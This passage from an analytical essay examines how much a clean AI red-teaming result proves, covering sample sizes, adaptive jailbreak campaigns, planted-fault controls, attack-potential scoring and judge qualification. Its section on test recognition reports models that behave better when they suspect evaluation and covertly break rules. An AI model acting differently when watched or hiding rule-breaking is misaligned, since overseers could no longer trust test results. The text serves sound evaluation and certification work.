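The regulator multiplies the odds that the model is risky by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. Kaur's example uses AdvBench (a public set of 520 harmful requests) and a risky rate of 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 0.77, so a regulator who began with even odds would still see a 44 per cent chance that the model is risky.

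Kaur also calculates the chance of false certification, in which a model with a given failure rate passes with no failures. For 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 59.4 per cent. The next table shows how many independent prompts different claims need.

| What a clean result should achieve | Risky rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
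| Halve the odds that the model is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5 per cent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur works for APIsec, a security-testing firm that could benefit from stricter testing requirements, but anyone can check the calculations. All the sample sizes in the table follow from the formulas.

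If the provider's 5,000 prompts were independent, a clean result would cut the odds that the model has a 1-in-1,000 failure rate to less than a tenth of their earlier value. With an effective sample of 1,470, it would only about halve those odds. The test is weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000 in either case, because a model that fails that often would pass all 5,000 prompts about 61 per cent of the time even if they were independent.

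How much a regulator should require testing to reduce the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than a needless delay, should want those odds reduced by a factor of 100. Comparing two models takes even more testing. Testers need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new version fails half as often as an old one with a 1 per cent failure rate.

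Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises regulators to require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The advice seems right for fixed sets of prompts. The exact boundary matters less, since it depends on the budget and on how far apart the two hypothetical rates are.

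One of Kaur's arguments for the value of clean results is weaker than it looks. At a risky rate of 1 per cent, Kaur finds that a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is correct, but a risky model should fail on about five of the 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable. A single failure suggests that the model is risky and carries less evidence than a clean result only when the risky rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

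### Adaptive campaigns and positive controls

The sample sizes in the table apply to prompts that testers fix in advance. An adaptive attacker uses each answer to write its next prompt, so its attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, whether it contains 100 attempts or 5,000. To get a second trial, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first run.

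One trial can still be strong evidence if the campaign distinguishes well between risky and acceptable models. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of risky models it breaks and q<sub>0</sub> the share of acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>). Suppose a campaign breaks 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is risky fall to a ninth of their previous value. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if a risky model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000.

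Another campaign might also break 90 per cent of risky models but break 85 per cent of acceptable ones too, perhaps because its judge flags harmless answers. A clean result from it cuts the odds that the model is risky by only a third, and even five such results are weaker evidence than one from the better kind of campaign. The two campaigns have the same attack success rate against risky models but differ in what Kaur calls discrimination, the ability to separate risky models from acceptable ones. A caption in Kaur's paper gives the difference as two orders of magnitude, but by Kaur's own measure it is about fivefold per campaign.

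These rates are invented, and a real provider would have to measure its own. To estimate q<sub>1</sub>, the provider needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. It might train a copy of its model to reveal a forbidden recipe under certain conditions, then run the campaign against the copy several times from scratch. This resembles mutation adequacy in software testing. Without a control, the provider can't tell whether the campaign found nothing because the model is robust or because the attacker is weak. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes this rate.

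A few runs against a control are not enough. If nine out of ten campaigns find the planted fault, the estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. At 55 per cent, with q<sub>0</sub> at 10 per cent, a clean campaign would only halve the odds of a fault. The planted fault also has to be as hard to find as the one the regulator is concerned about, and a model that recognises tests may not show a fault in testing that the control does show. Estimating q<sub>0</sub> is harder still, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

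### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester may be able to learn about rare failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, estimated how close each test prompt came to producing a failure and projected the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, testers estimate the probability p of the forbidden output. They can sample many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.
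2. They convert p into the score −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it, for example to the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would reach.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low.

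This is useful for a developer who wants an early warning, but a tenfold error is large for a regulator deciding whether a model passes. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and later ones come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

The method can fail, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They say an accurate forecast requires that the highest scores continue along a straight line and that the test include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures in use. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, it was too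 low by a factor of about 60.

An underestimate is the more dangerous error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The 5,000 English prompts could lead to an underestimate if the model's worst failures occurred in Swahili, since a trend among English prompts need not continue into another language. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. However, the language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score may improve the score without making the model safer.

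### Counting faults nobody has seen

Ecologists have long estimated how many species their samples missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the species seen only once or twice provide the useful evidence. If there are many of them, there are probably others that nobody has seen. Efron and Thisted applied the idea to Shakespeare's vocabulary and estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his known works. Software researchers have used it too, and *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites a method that treats software testing as species discovery.

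The simplest version is the Good–Turing estimate. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations so far whose type has appeared exactly once. Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks, and ten of them each use a technique seen in no other attack. The chance that the next successful attack will use a new technique is about 10/200, or 5 per cent.

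A clean result contains no successful attacks for the method to sort into types and count. Even with many successful attacks, the method's guarantee is loose. A bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that, with 5,000 independent observations, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth 95 per cent of the time. The actual error is often smaller, but a 7-point guarantee is no use for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

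The answer also depends on what counts as a species. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped texts from language models by the words they shared. With a fine grouping, nearly every text was its own species, so the estimated chance of finding a new species stayed close to 100 per cent. Red teamers could get almost any result by changing how finely they divide attack techniques.

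The observations must also be independent draws from one source, and those from an adaptive attacker are not. The attacker CtH used one technique in over 99 per cent of its successes. A Good–Turing estimate would suggest that CtH had almost nothing new to find, although other attackers succeeded with techniques it rarely used. Species counting can help a red team decide whether to continue a varied search, but it cannot support a claim that no faults remain.

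### Whether attack prompts are a sample of anything

All these calculations treat the test prompts as a random sample from some population. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use to predict reliability. Attack prompts are not representative, because they target weak spots. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) says that automated red teaming therefore "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation". On this view, the provider's 0.06 per cent is not a failure rate for any population of prompts.

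They define the population of prompts before testing. A separate language model turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed procedure, so every possible prompt has a definite probability. They then search for bad behaviour in stages. At each stage, they keep the prompts with the worst results, generate similar ones, and record what share of the population remains. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach the worst 1 in 1,000. This lets them focus on failures while keeping track of how rare those failures are.

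Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for excessively long answers and ten of those for repetitive ones. They could estimate probabilities from as few as 200 evaluations, but did not test for harmful content. The probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model to generate the prompts, and they describe the results as reference measures, not estimates of what happens in deployment. Such measures can still help compare models under the same conditions, much as a standard driving cycle lets buyers compare cars' fuel consumption.

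More simply, the provider could publish its templates and its rules for varying them, then draw the test prompts at random from everything the rules can produce. A statistical bound on the failure rate would then have a clear meaning, provided it allowed for any clustering in the draw. But it would apply only to prompts from that generator. Kaur shows that a clean result on one population puts no limit on the failure rate in another without a further assumption linking them.

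Sampling from real conversations, or close imitations of them, would make the population more like actual use. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI does this in its deployment simulation, but that the method loses precision when failures are very rare. The method also weights each jailbreak by how often people use it now, and that frequency may change quickly once somebody publishes the jailbreak.

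Repeated campaigns with positive controls seem the better solution for deliberate attacks, because each trial is then a whole campaign and nobody has to define the population its prompts represent. A regulator could specify which faults to plant in the control models and how often a campaign must find them before a clean result counts.

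## How closely the test resembles real attackers and real use

A campaign that finds every fault planted in a control model may still be weaker than real attackers. The model being tested may also behave differently because the prompts look nothing like everyday use. Both concerns apply to the provider's 5,000 prompts, because the software did not adapt them when the model refused, and the model may have easily recognised the templates as a test.

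### Standards that assume an attacker

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target assumes that failures happen by chance, so separate guidance covers deliberate attacks. The main document on methods is DO-356A, known in Europe as ED-203A. It describes both checking that security measures meet their requirements and refutation, in which evaluators act as attackers and try to make the protection fail, for example by trying to break in or bombarding an interface with malformed data.

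Refutation is aviation's nearest equivalent to red teaming. In both, if the evaluators fail to break in, the result is only as convincing as the effort they made.

For road vehicles, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity in cars, goods vehicles and some other types. According to the *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, authorities must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not tested its security measures sufficiently. They also run or take part in tests themselves, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. This gives them more power over manufacturers than they would have if they only read test reports. But "sufficient" leaves open the same question as the AI Act does.

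*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the regulation maps closely to ISO 21434. That standard gives manufacturers a way to rate how feasible an attack is by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The method comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems.

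### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for evaluators, gives every attack a score called its attack potential. The score is the sum of points for five factors:

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layperson | 8 for experts in several fields |
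| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for secrets known to a few individuals |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access lasting a month or more, or at least 100 samples |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment |

The developer states in advance how strong an attacker the product will resist. Evaluators then look for attacks and score the ones that work. At the basic level of resistance, a product fails if any working attack scores below 10. The minimum rises to 14 for enhanced-basic, 20 for moderate and 25 for high. A product evaluated at the high level fails if a working attack scores 21, although it could have passed at the moderate level.

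The handbook's worked example is a terminal that requires a code of four to six digits. The system bans repeated digits and simple runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. It also locks after six wrong guesses, so a careful attacker can make at most 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layperson could do this within days using standard equipment, so the handbook gives the attack 1 point, and the lock fails at every level.

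A certified product can still have known weaknesses, provided that only a stronger attacker than the one specified in its claim could exploit them. This is a weaker claim than "the model resists misuse", but it is more useful because it specifies which attackers the product resists. It also suits generative models. Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. If so, a rule that allowed no successful attacks would fail every model, and regulators couldn't use the results to tell which models were better protected.

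The points are a matter of judgement. The handbook says its values are not mathematically proven and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses together may make a product easier to attack than their separate scores suggest. The score only covers attacks that somebody has found, so if the evaluators miss an easy one, the product's rating will be too high.

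### Attacks that are hard to find and easy to copy

A jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to discover may take someone else ten seconds to paste into a chatbot. Smartcard evaluators face a similar problem, because a criminal who learns to read a card's secret key can publish the instructions. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, therefore gives one score for discovering an attack and another for repeating it on another card, then adds the two. It assumes the worst case, in which the discoverer shares everything.

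Suppose an expert spends seven weeks with specialised equipment to find a prompt that unlocks a chatbot, using only public information and unlimited access. The general Common Criteria table gives 7 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The total of 17 falls in the moderate range, so the chatbot could still qualify for enhanced-basic resistance.

On the smartcard table, discovery earns 13 points. Repetition adds only 2, because a layperson can do it within minutes on an ordinary computer. The total of 15 is too low for any rating. The smartcard method seems the better guide for models on the open internet, since people share jailbreaks freely. A provider can block a published prompt, whereas a card issuer could not block an attack on millions of cards already in people's wallets, but other users may have exploited the prompt by then.

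Two other features of the smartcard method would be useful for AI. Evaluators may work with "open samples", versions of the product that let them bypass some protections and so find weak spots faster. They then calculate the score twice, once for an attacker who has such a sample and once for an attacker who does not, and normally use the lower result. The sample itself adds points based on how closely the developer guards it.

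The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires providers to give evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, but it does not explain how to account for that access when judging the attacks they find. The double calculation would stop providers from dismissing an attack merely because the testers had privileged access. It would also stop testers from treating an attack as easy if outsiders would need months to reproduce it.

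The ENISA document also gives about three person-months as the expected effort for testing a new chip at the highest level, though a laboratory may deviate if it explains why to the certification body. Attacks that would take longer still count. Evaluators can estimate the full time from partial results, but they must justify the estimate with measurements or analysis, not a lucky success. An AI tester could make the same kind of estimate for an attack that succeeds more often as the computing budget grows.

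### A budget for automated attacks

Elapsed time is a poor measure of the effort behind an automated attack on a model. An attacker who rents more computers can make a month's worth of attempts in an afternoon, which would lower the score for elapsed time even though the effort was the same. The number of attempts and the cost of computing are better measures. The other factors need less change. Expertise becomes the quality of the attacking model and its operators, and knowledge covers information about the system prompt and filters.

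A regulator could turn these factors into a minimum budget for each level of resistance. The figures here are invented:

| | Basic | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Public tool, used as supplied | Attacking model that adapts to the target's answers | Attacking model trained against this target, with expert operators |
| Attempts per forbidden goal | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Computing cost per campaign | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
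| Knowledge | Public documents | System prompt | System prompt and design of the filters |
| Separate campaigns | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The model would reach a level if none of the campaigns at that level produced the forbidden output. A regulator might require high resistance to requests for help with nerve agents and basic resistance to requests for insults. The provider with 5,000 clean prompts would not reach even the basic level, because it tried each prompt once and did only one run.

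A regulator can check the budget rule before seeing any results. The rule cannot guarantee that testers spend the money well, so campaigns would also have to find the faults planted in positive controls. Passing at the high level would not mean that an attack of that strength never works. After 20 campaigns with no successful attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is still about 14 per cent.

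The Code of Practice is much vaguer, since testers only have to match the misuse actors relevant to a provider's risk scenarios. It lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the possible sources of risk. Common Criteria also treats motivation as part of attack potential, but assigns it no points because it is hard to quantify. The provider has to design a test around these factors without a scale for rating them.

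A scale would make the Code's demands easier to compare. The Code describes only one attacker in detail, a team of ten professionals trying to steal the model. If their attack takes three months and needs expert skill and specialised equipment but no inside knowledge, it scores 20 points on the general Common Criteria table. If the same attack takes five months, it scores 25. A five-month attack is beyond what even the highest Common Criteria level requires a product to resist, so the team is a very strong attacker by the standards of security certification.

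Developers differ greatly in how much they disclose about how they try to draw out what a model can do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, published a table comparing eight developers' disclosures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave some details, but the entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud were all "Not Mentioned". These five companies may have done such work without reporting it, but a regulator could not use undisclosed work to judge a test that found no problems.

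Even the three companies that gave details are hard to compare. Anthropic reported results from five attempts per question on a virology test, OpenAI from 12 attempts on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also used versions of the model without the usual refusals, but did not say in which evaluations.

Part of this work is also hard to write down as a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own testers that covers prompt design, tool use and fixing obvious failures, but it treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. A budget can set a minimum for spending and attempts, but testers still need skill to use it well.

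### Defences against fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence against ideas that predate it, but real attackers can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used attacks that adapt to the target on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of the 12.

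The researchers who ran the earlier tests honestly reported how well each defence handled a known set of attacks, but then drew a conclusion about attackers in general. The new result is a serious warning to any regulator who accepts a clean run on a public attack set. However, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and a commercial product may also limit the number of attempts or suspend suspicious accounts. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows how weak the defences were against a strong attacker, but it does not predict how often an ordinary misuser would succeed.

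Stronger models can resist many adaptive attacks. For example, AUTOPI's search through its list of techniques succeeded in a far smaller share of scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5 than against Qwen3.6-35B. An adaptive test can therefore distinguish between models, which makes it useful for certification.

Kaur's explanation for the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is that a model may refuse particular wordings (which Kaur calls behavioural safety) without a general tendency to avoid the harm itself (structural safety). Published attacks that change only the tense, language or format of a request suggest that a model can have the first without the second. The risk is greatest for public test sets, because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which improves refusals on exactly the prompts in the test.

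Alongside the usual success rate, Kaur recommends reporting how consistently the model responds when testers rephrase a request without changing its meaning. Kaur also recommends reporting the difference in success between familiar families of attack and those the developer has not seen. If a model withstands 99 per cent of familiar attacks but only 70 per cent of unfamiliar ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will perform in its first month on the market.

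The unseen attack families have to stay unseen, which is difficult once a provider has the results, because it will want to fix whatever failed and will then know those attacks. An outside body could hold a reserve of attacks and replace those it has used. But this would still be a fixed test if the software did not adjust its attacks to the model's answers, so the reserve should complement an adaptive campaign.

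### How success grows with the number of attempts

Most attackers do not give up after one refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At one cent each, those attempts would cost about $7. A system whose failure rate sounds low in a test report may therefore have little protection against an attacker who automates the attempts.

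Real results do not follow the formula exactly, because some goals are much harder than others. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong prompt injections from the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Success rate reported | Success rate if every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 10 | 33.6 per cent | 38 per cent |
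| 100 | 63.0 per cent | 99 per cent |

The simple formula predicts the success rate fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100. By then, the attacker has probably broken the easier cases, and the remaining ones resist most further attempts. So testers have to measure the success rate for 100 attempts, because they cannot reliably calculate it from the rate for one.

If the attack success rate has almost stopped rising by the end of the testing budget, an attacker with a somewhat larger budget may gain little, but if it is still climbing steeply, the final figure mainly reflects where the testers stopped. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) found that success kept rising over thousands of attempts on several models, roughly along a power law. After 10,000 attempts per request, the rate reached 89 per cent for GPT-4o and 78 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.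 Newer models may do better, but a success rate based on one attempt per request would show neither the rate after many attempts nor the trend.

If no attack succeeds, there is no success curve to plot, so the report has to describe the attack budget used. Another laboratory can then challenge a claim such as "no success in 10,000 adaptive attempts per goal" by making 20,000.

Providers may object that their products would stop an attacker long before the ten-thousandth attempt, which is a fair point if they can demonstrate it. In the Common Criteria example, evaluators accounted for the terminal's lock by calculating how many guesses an hour it allowed. Model testers could likewise run a campaign against the complete product, with its account limits switched on, and count the attempts that get through. They would have to let the attacker open several accounts, as a real one would. Account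 limits offer no protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the test should allow more attempts.

### Public attack sets and ordinary conversations

A test with a strong attacker may not resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two public attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. One method compared the words in each text, giving more weight to rare ones, and the other used a neural network to compare the texts' meaning.

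Prompts in the attack sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Their average similarity to one another was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. Two more statistical measures separated the attack sets from the conversations.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, because requests for help with crimes share a subject and ordinary users ask about many subjects. A set of 500 cooking questions would probably also resemble each other more than they resemble a random sample of conversations. The comparison does show that the failure rate on AdvBench is not a valid estimate of the failure rate among ordinary users.

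Kaur found that the two attack sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022, depending on the measure) as they were from the ordinary queries (0.014 to 0.020), even though both sets are supposed to represent harmful requests. A clean result on one set is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a provider's result could depend on which one it chooses.

Kaur notes that ordinary conversations are only part of a model's use, which also includes deliberate attacks. An attack set could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intended. To check this, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Another limit is that the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M date from 2023, before people commonly used models as agents that browse websites or edit files.

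Text similarity is also an indirect measure of what a regulator needs to know, because even a perfect match in wording would not show that the failure rates match. Two prompts that differ by one word can get opposite responses, and two that share no words may exploit the same weakness.

Providers can judge how realistic a test is better than outside researchers can, because they can study attacks in their own traffic. A provider could sample the attacks it detected in the past month, remove personal data, and measure how many resemble something in its test. This would miss undetected attacks, which may be the most important ones, but it would still show whether the test ignored methods already in common use. Kaur thinks the field should prioritize collecting real attacks over enlarging existing test sets. This seems right, because adding another thousand prompts of the same kind to AdvBench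 would not make it more realistic.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car engine, a language model may have been trained on thousands of test protocols. It can detect signs of a test, such as a scenario that is too neat, a placeholder company name, or a request that resembles a published benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness or test awareness. It matters for certification if the model then behaves differently.

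In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked models to identify the tests among 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These models were good at the task when asked, but the study did not show that they use the ability unprompted.

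Evidence from developers suggests that some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The true share may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal activity related to this awareness, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases.

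OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research found a similar effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which studied covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. Awareness of being tested made models less likely to take such actions, so part of their good behaviour in the tests was a response to being tested.

The Code of Practice lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, but does not set a level of test awareness above which a result no longer counts.

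A simple calculation shows how much the problem could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a share a of test prompts and always behaves well on those. On the remaining prompts, it fails at its normal rate p. The failure rate in the test is then:

(1 − a) × p

If the model detects that 90 per cent of the prompts are tests, only about 500 of the provider's 5,000 prompts provide information about normal behaviour. Even if all the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the normal failure rate would rise from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent. If the model detects every test prompt, the test cannot set an upper bound on that rate, even with five million prompts.

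Kaur also argues that a model that detects an evaluation may adopt one strategy across different kinds of tests, such as refusing everything suspicious. The benchmark, the red team and the interview-style audit would then all measure that same strategy, so they would look like three independent sources of evidence but provide little more than one. A regulator should therefore ask how many tests there were and whether they share features that could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

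Test awareness can also raise measured failure rates. A model that treats a request as an exercise with no real consequences may comply when it would otherwise refuse, so some jailbreaks might work in the laboratory but fail in practice. Testers should therefore not assume that real failure rates are higher than measured ones, although regulators have more reason to worry about tests that underestimate failure rates.

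### Defeat devices and on-road tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that recognised its test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in some of the cars detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emission controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, which regulators call a defeat device.

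More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, because the software would have recognised those too. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU was already preparing on-road tests, and since September 2017 new types of car have had to pass one as well as the laboratory test. At first, a car's nitrogen oxide emissions on the road could be up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but regulators later tightened this allowance.

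AI regulators could borrow both parts of this solution by requiring measurements from real use and stating how far those may exceed the test result before the provider has to explain the difference. A provider might compare the rate of harmful answers in a random sample of live conversations with the rate on test prompts of the same kind. A large gap would show that the test result was a poor guide to real use, though it would not prove that the model recognised the test, because users may have asked harder questions.

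Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, and there is no separate piece of code for investigators to find. A ban on defeat devices would therefore apply to a developer who trained a model to cheat, but not to one whose model learned to cheat from its training data unintentionally. To cover the second developer, the law would have to set a requirement for the model's behaviour, whatever caused it.

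On-road tests also work because every drive produces exhaust to measure. A model's worst failures may occur once in millions of conversations, so a sample of ordinary use could easily contain none. Testers can put a dangerous request into an otherwise realistic conversation, but the request itself may reveal the test. Nobody on the road is trying to make the car pollute more, so an equivalent test for a model would reveal little about how it responds to a determined attacker. Regulators would still need adaptive campaigns to test that.

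Model testers can make a test resemble real use more easily than emissions testers can, because a copied conversation can be identical to the original, while a car under test has a portable instrument hanging off the back. If the provider replays real conversations through a new model before release, each one looks genuine until the new model starts to answer differently. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the tester also has to imitate the websites, files and colleagues that the agent deals with, and any of these may look false.

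## Whether the scoring can be trusted

A clean result depends on the automated judge as much as on the attacks. The judge scored the provider's 5,000 answers, and unless somebody also read them, the only evidence that they were harmless is that the judge did not flag them. Aircraft and car engineers use automated checkers too, and their standards specify when a company must show that a checker works before relying on it.

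### Rules for tools in aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers call this step tool qualification, and its guideline is DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from a user group of the two bodies that publish these guidelines, explains that a tool needs qualification when it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the aircraft's computer, usually doesn't need qualification because engineers test the resulting program. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces.

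There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. They depend on the level of the aircraft software and on what a faulty tool could do to it, as set out in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017):

| What a faulty tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
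| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to drop another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the one thing it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why dropping another check matters. DO-178C deliberately uses several checks that could catch the same error. A program that checks code against a style standard replaces one of them, but if engineers also cite its result as a reason to skip a different check, they remove a second one.

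Most tools are at TQL-5, which has 14 objectives, compared with 76 for TQL-1. FAS describes TQL-5 as a full black-box approach because the applicant needs no evidence of how the tool was developed. This is useful for AI because a provider could hardly produce such evidence when the judge is a language model.

Under ISO 26262, engineers first ask whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce an error into the car or hide one. If it could, they ask how likely they are to prevent or notice the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives three grades for this: high confidence, medium confidence and everything else. These lead to tool confidence levels 1, 2 and 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification.

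For level 3 tools in the most safety-critical parts of a car, TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools* lists two highly recommended methods: validating the tool against its requirements, or developing it to a safety standard. It ranks a good record in earlier projects lower.

### Classifying the attack generator and the judge

If the provider uses the attack generator and the judge only for testing, neither can insert an error into the model. Many developers also train their models on successful attacks or on the judge's scores. When they do, both tools belong in the top row of the aviation table, because a judge that approves some type of harmful answer could teach the model to give it.

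When used only for testing, the generator resembles one of Pothon's examples for the bottom row, a tool that writes test procedures from test cases. People can check its prompts for the techniques it was supposed to use, but this doesn't show which attacks it failed to produce, so the provider also needs to run it against positive controls.

The judge replaces a person who would read the answers, so it also belongs in the bottom row. It moves up a row if the provider uses its verdict to justify skipping something else, such as a human red team. For the most serious harms, the judge would then have to meet TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does and some detail about its architecture. Nobody can currently describe a language model that fully. Pothon notes that an applicant in this position may still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can then claim credit only for the check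 the tool performs. The same rule would suit AI. A qualified judge could replace the person reading the answers, but the provider would still have to carry out every other required test.

The car standard is more useful here because it considers each possible malfunction separately. People often review flagged answers before they report a jailbreak, so they would notice most false alarms. Nobody normally reviews unflagged answers, so a missed jailbreak would be found only by chance. A judge used to support a clean result is therefore at tool confidence level 3. The provider could ask people to read a random sample of unflagged answers, but if missed jailbreaks are rare, a small sample will probably contain none, so the provider has to validate the judge itself.

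### False alarms and misses

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged attacks that succeeded, and it depends on both rates and on how often attacks succeed.

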